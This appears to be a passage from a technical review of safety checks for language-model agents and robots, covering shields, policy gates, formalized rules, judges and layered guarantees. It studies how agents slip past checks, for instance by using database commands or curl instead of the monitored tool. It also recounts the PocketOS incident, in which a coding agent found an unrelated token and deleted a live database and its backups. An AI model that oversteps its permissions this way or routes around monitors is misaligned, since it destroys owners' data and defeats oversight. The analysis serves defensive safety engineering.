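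Du and Chan also outline why the combination should remain stable. If the controller can absorb bounded disturbances and the language model's errors are bounded with high probability, the robot stays close to its intended behaviour. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they found almost no systems with a full proof. No one has established a bound on how wrong a language model's output can be. Even a robot that stays close to its intended path can be unsafe, since one that strays by 10 cm can hit a mug 5 cm from the path.

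A stronger arrangement is a controller that is safe for every value the language model can set. In the braking example, the model could set the target speed, because even if it set it to 10 m/s, the shield would block any command that left the robot too little room to stop. But if the model could also change the assumed braking rate from 2 to 4 m/s², the shield would calculate a stopping distance of 0.125 m instead of 0.25 m and let the robot hit the wall. A developer should therefore keep the braking rate, the safety margins and the list of obstacles out of the model's control. AEGIS doesn't fully meet this condition, because a vision-language model selects which object to treat as the obstacle.

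Setting goals for robots with a learned planner can make them much more capable without weakening safety. Guo and colleagues used a planner, though not a language model, to choose short-term targets for a group of robots while a fixed controller prevented collisions. In a simulated drone task, the planner raised the success rate from 42.9% to 93.7%, and more than 99% of drones stayed safe with or without it. In another task, success rose by only one point. All of these tasks involved moving through space, and the researchers say their controller is less suited to handling objects.

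That limit matters for robot arms because a controller that accepts only target positions doesn't let the language model set how hard to press a sponge. The model also responds too slowly to catch a slipping cup, so the controller has to do so without it. SafeHarness leaves the final movement of a grasp to a trained policy, and its route check doesn't cover that movement. Safety margins also restrict where the robot can go, since a 12 cm clearance rules out any gap between obstacles that is narrower than 24 cm.

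This arrangement works well while the robot arm carries the cup past the mug to the shelf. If the cup stands right against the mug, no grasp satisfies a 12 cm clearance. The developer then has to either allow a closer approach with weaker assurance or have the robot leave the cup and ask someone to move the mug.

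## What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees for verifiers, monitors, gates and shields all rest on four premises, which extend those of Agent-C's proof:

1. The specification says what the developer meant.
2. The check sees the true state of the world.
3. Every consequential action passes through the check.
4. The check decides before the action takes effect, and blocks the action if the check itself breaks down.

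If all four hold and the check is sound, no action can break the intended rule, whatever the model writes. The published proofs show that this conclusion follows from the premises. They can't show that the premises are true of a particular airline's software, and a single false one can let a violation through:

| False premise | What goes wrong | Resulting violation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The developer wrote "24 hours since the last change" instead of "since purchase" | A customer changes a seat on a week-old booking, and the agent can then cancel it |
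| True state | The airport uploads boarding records once an hour | The agent cancels the trip of a passenger who boarded ten minutes ago |
| Coverage | The agent can also run database commands | It marks a part-flown booking as cancelled without calling the cancellation tool |
| Timing and failure | The flown-status service is down, and the software lets the call through | The agent cancels a part-flown trip |

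In the first three rows the check works as designed, so its own log would show no violation.

### Translating a policy into rules

Language models can now write formal rules that usually compile. In *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules in the operating system, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules, all of which compiled on the first or second attempt. But a rule can compile and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. A PDDL file describes a whole task, so the error rate for a single short prohibition is probably lower.

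Results on the airline policy are better but uneven. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the policy into 16 prohibitions in a single call, and these gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. *NOMOS* used a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, and found that 29 of its 79 candidate rules for the airline (36.7%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13.2%) could not work as written. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, which blocked the two tools that identify customers.

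A simple program can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It can't detect a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. For example, the NOMOS compiler turned the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Replaying the rule on recorded conversations exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

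Replay finds rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal missing rules. With the repaired rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke a separate, hand-written set of rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Of the 40 violations left in the shop, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had never encoded, one about where refunds go and one banning the exchange of an item for itself.

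Some errors start in the policy. The airline's agent must get a "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking, but the policy doesn't say whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The airline has to decide which it meant before anyone can translate the policy correctly. The agent without a gate broke the rules in 66.3% of its state-changing calls if every change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one is enough for the whole batch.

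### What human review adds

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes an Amazon service that translates a policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. A language model turns the policy into variables and rules, which people can correct. Three models then each translate the chatbot's answer into those variables. In its strictest setting, the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree and a solver proves that the answer follows from the policy.

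An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, but they use the word in an unusual sense. They subtract the share of wrong approvals among all decisions from 100%, so a service that approved nothing would get a perfect score. These are the 1,689 decisions in their main test, in which nobody had corrected the translated policies:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the policy | 169 | 962 |
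| Answer does not follow | 10 | 548 |

The ten wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions, but 1.8% of the answers that should have failed and 5.6% of the approvals. The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

A case study on Ryanair's refund policy measured the effect of human correction. The service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers before correction and none afterwards. (The paper gives the first rate as 8.7%, but its counts give 11%.) With so few wrong answers, the true rate after correction could still be as high as 15%. The correction took several person-hours, partly because the reviewers had to settle questions that the policy leaves open. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. The automatic translation had also turned a general statement near the beginning of the policy into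 an absolute rule, which contradicted exceptions listed later.

Reviewers can also misread a formal rule. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave people a tool that describes in plain words which requests a policy allows. Their accuracy on the hardest part of a review task rose from 39% to 93%. He et al. had to correct Soteria's rules while auditing its results, so even specialists should expect to find mistakes after testing begins. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends test scenarios from independent authors, and mutation tests, in which a developer deliberately changes a rule to see whether any test fails.

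A perfect translation still permits whatever the policy fails to forbid. Kanchi's agents interfered with each other's releases using permissions they legitimately held. In the NOMOS tests on a simulated bank, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

### Rules with no decidable test

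Review cannot turn "do not mislead the customer" into a specification, because a program would have to work out what the customer believes after reading a message. No database records that belief, and the wording of the message alone doesn't determine it. For example, "You can cancel within 24 hours of purchase" is part of the airline's policy, but it misleads a customer who has already flown the first segment. A developer can formalize parts of the rule, for instance by requiring every quoted price to match the database, but a judge has to assess the rest.

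The airline policy already contains rules of this kind. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces its opening, which bans "subjective recommendations or comments" and requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer confirms it. A program can look for the customer's "yes", but deciding whether the agent listed the right details takes judgement.

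Judges should handle only what a program can't, because they also get checkable facts wrong. NOMOS compared its hand-written checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 calls, chosen to include many violations. The two disagreed on 77. According to the records, the judge was wrong in 30 of these cases and the checker in 3, while nearly all the others depended on how the policy was read. In four cases the judge decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour limit.

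*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that breaks a policy into narrow questions for a small model and uses ordinary code for the counting, the exceptions and the final verdict. Its verdicts varied much less between repeated runs than those of large reasoning models, but they can still be consistently wrong. A strong model, rather than a solver, checks the resulting program against the policy. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that this gives up formal guarantees in order to cover policies that no solver accepts.

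### Permission rules that users write

Translation errors might matter less if users wrote the rules themselves. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another had a model review the actions. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

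The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the people who decided case by case and 14.5 points below the model's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved more than half of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

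The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing rules in advance. Some participants may also have been happy with the extra actions. Either way, an "ask" rule can't serve as a hard constraint.

To enforce a rule about consequences, such as "never delete", the software also needs labels that identify which tools delete things. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 100 unfamiliar tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69% of the tools.

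### Missing facts

A correct rule gives the wrong answer when it works from wrong facts. Robots have sensing errors, and booking systems have late or missing records. Two rules that sound alike can treat a missing record in opposite ways:

| Rule | Flown | Unflown | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the cancellation if the customer has flown | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Allow the cancellation only if the customer has not flown | Block | Allow | Block |

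The second form is safer for a hard constraint. NOMOS describes a case where the first form failed. A rule for a simulated Slack workspace banned messages to unknown recipients, but it checked a "recipient" argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. A broader rule stopped all of them, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

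The guarantees also depend on where facts come from. The NOMOS gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, a password that lets programs use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created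 the token to add and remove web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deleting volumes. One request removed the volume and the backups inside it in nine seconds.

This was mainly a failure of coverage. The agent sent its request with curl, a general program for contacting web services, so a monitor attached only to a "delete volume" tool would have had nothing to check. The agent's instructions didn't stop it either. One rule it repeated afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but deleting a volume isn't a git command. The agent's explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards on request.

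Railway's safeguard did not cover the route the agent took. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the website, while a deletion through the API was immediate. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee gave the same explanation to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

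A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Railway's server would have refused the request however the agent sent it, because the volume can only be reached through that server. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to a single project or environment existed, but the token creation process didn't make that choice obvious. Neither mentions a token that could manage domains and do nothing else.

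A confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete, such as a request sent to Crane's phone, would also have worked. A text box that requires the word "DELETE" is not enough, because an agent can type it. Yan's results suggest that people would approve some of these requests too. The 48-hour delay gives the owner time to reverse a deletion but doesn't prevent it.

### Slow and broken checks

An action can take effect before a slow check finishes. Amazon's service takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to check an answer. That may be acceptable for a question about refunds, but it is far too slow for a robot arm that makes 20 decisions a second.

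Checks also crash, and some gates then fail open. Suppose 5% of the cancellations an airline's agent proposes are forbidden and the check is down 0.1% of the time. If the gate fails open, it will let through one forbidden cancellation for every 20,000 proposed, five times a target rate of one in 100,000. If it fails closed, it will block about one legitimate cancellation in 1,000 until the check is working again. Yan's software asks the user when its classifier fails, so its protection then depends on the user's answer.

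### Combining layers

As with several judges, the value of a second layer depends on how often both layers miss the same violation. For two checks of the same rule,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two checks each miss 1% of violations and their errors are independent, 0.01% of violations get past both. If the second check instead misses half of the violations that get past the first, 0.5% get past both, which is 50 times as many.

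In the data from An and colleagues, the errors are far from independent. With a single translation, their service wrongly approved 27 of the 558 answers that should have failed, or 4.8%. Three independent translations with that error rate would all be wrong about 0.01% of the time, so a test of this size would probably contain no wrong approvals. When the service required three translations to agree, it still wrongly approved ten answers. Requiring agreement helped even less with judges, reducing wrong approvals from 35 with one judge to 30 with three.

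Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, propose layers that each guard a different property. In their example, a care robot has to visit several rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. The second uses sensor data to decide whether conditions are ones the robot is certified for, and the third controls speed and force during movement. Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, so the probabilities multiply along the chain:

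$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U) \times P(O \mid U) \times P(F \mid U, O)$$

where $U$, $O$ and $F$ are the events that the first, second and third guarantees hold. In this design an episode is unsafe if any layer fails, so extra layers cover more hazards but don't make up for one another's mistakes. Overlapping failures therefore have the opposite effect from the one they have on redundant checks:

| How the 1% failures overlap | Two checks of one rule: both miss | Three layers for different properties: at least one fails |
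|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 3% |
| Independently | 0.01% | 2.97% |
| Always | 1% | 1% |

Bensalem and colleagues are right that when failures are shared, assuming independence overestimates the risk for their design. A developer who reasoned the same way about two checks of one rule would badly underestimate the risk.

One of their formulas also overstates safety when three layers can all fail at once. For layers that each hold 99% of the time, it starts from the worst case, a 97% chance that all three hold, and adds the probability that each pair fails together. If all three always fail together, the result is 97% + 3% = 100%, but the true figure is 99%. The formula needs to subtract the probability that all three fail at once, which is a serious possibility when the layers run on the same language model.

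The paper's main claim is that no single layer is enough for overall safety. No one check has the information to judge a robot's instructions, surroundings and grip. But a check inside the booking system can be enough to enforce one rule about cancellations if the four premises hold. The paper reports no experiments, and its probabilities would be hard to measure because the steps of an episode depend on one another and every new model requires fresh estimates.

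Like a second judge, a second layer helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Removing the agent's access to the database prevents it from bypassing the cancellation tool, which a second gate on that tool can't do. The airline could also wait a few hours before making cancellations final and check them against updated boarding records in the meantime. That would catch any cancelled trip that was already part-flown, whichever premise had failed, as long as the check covered every cancelled booking.
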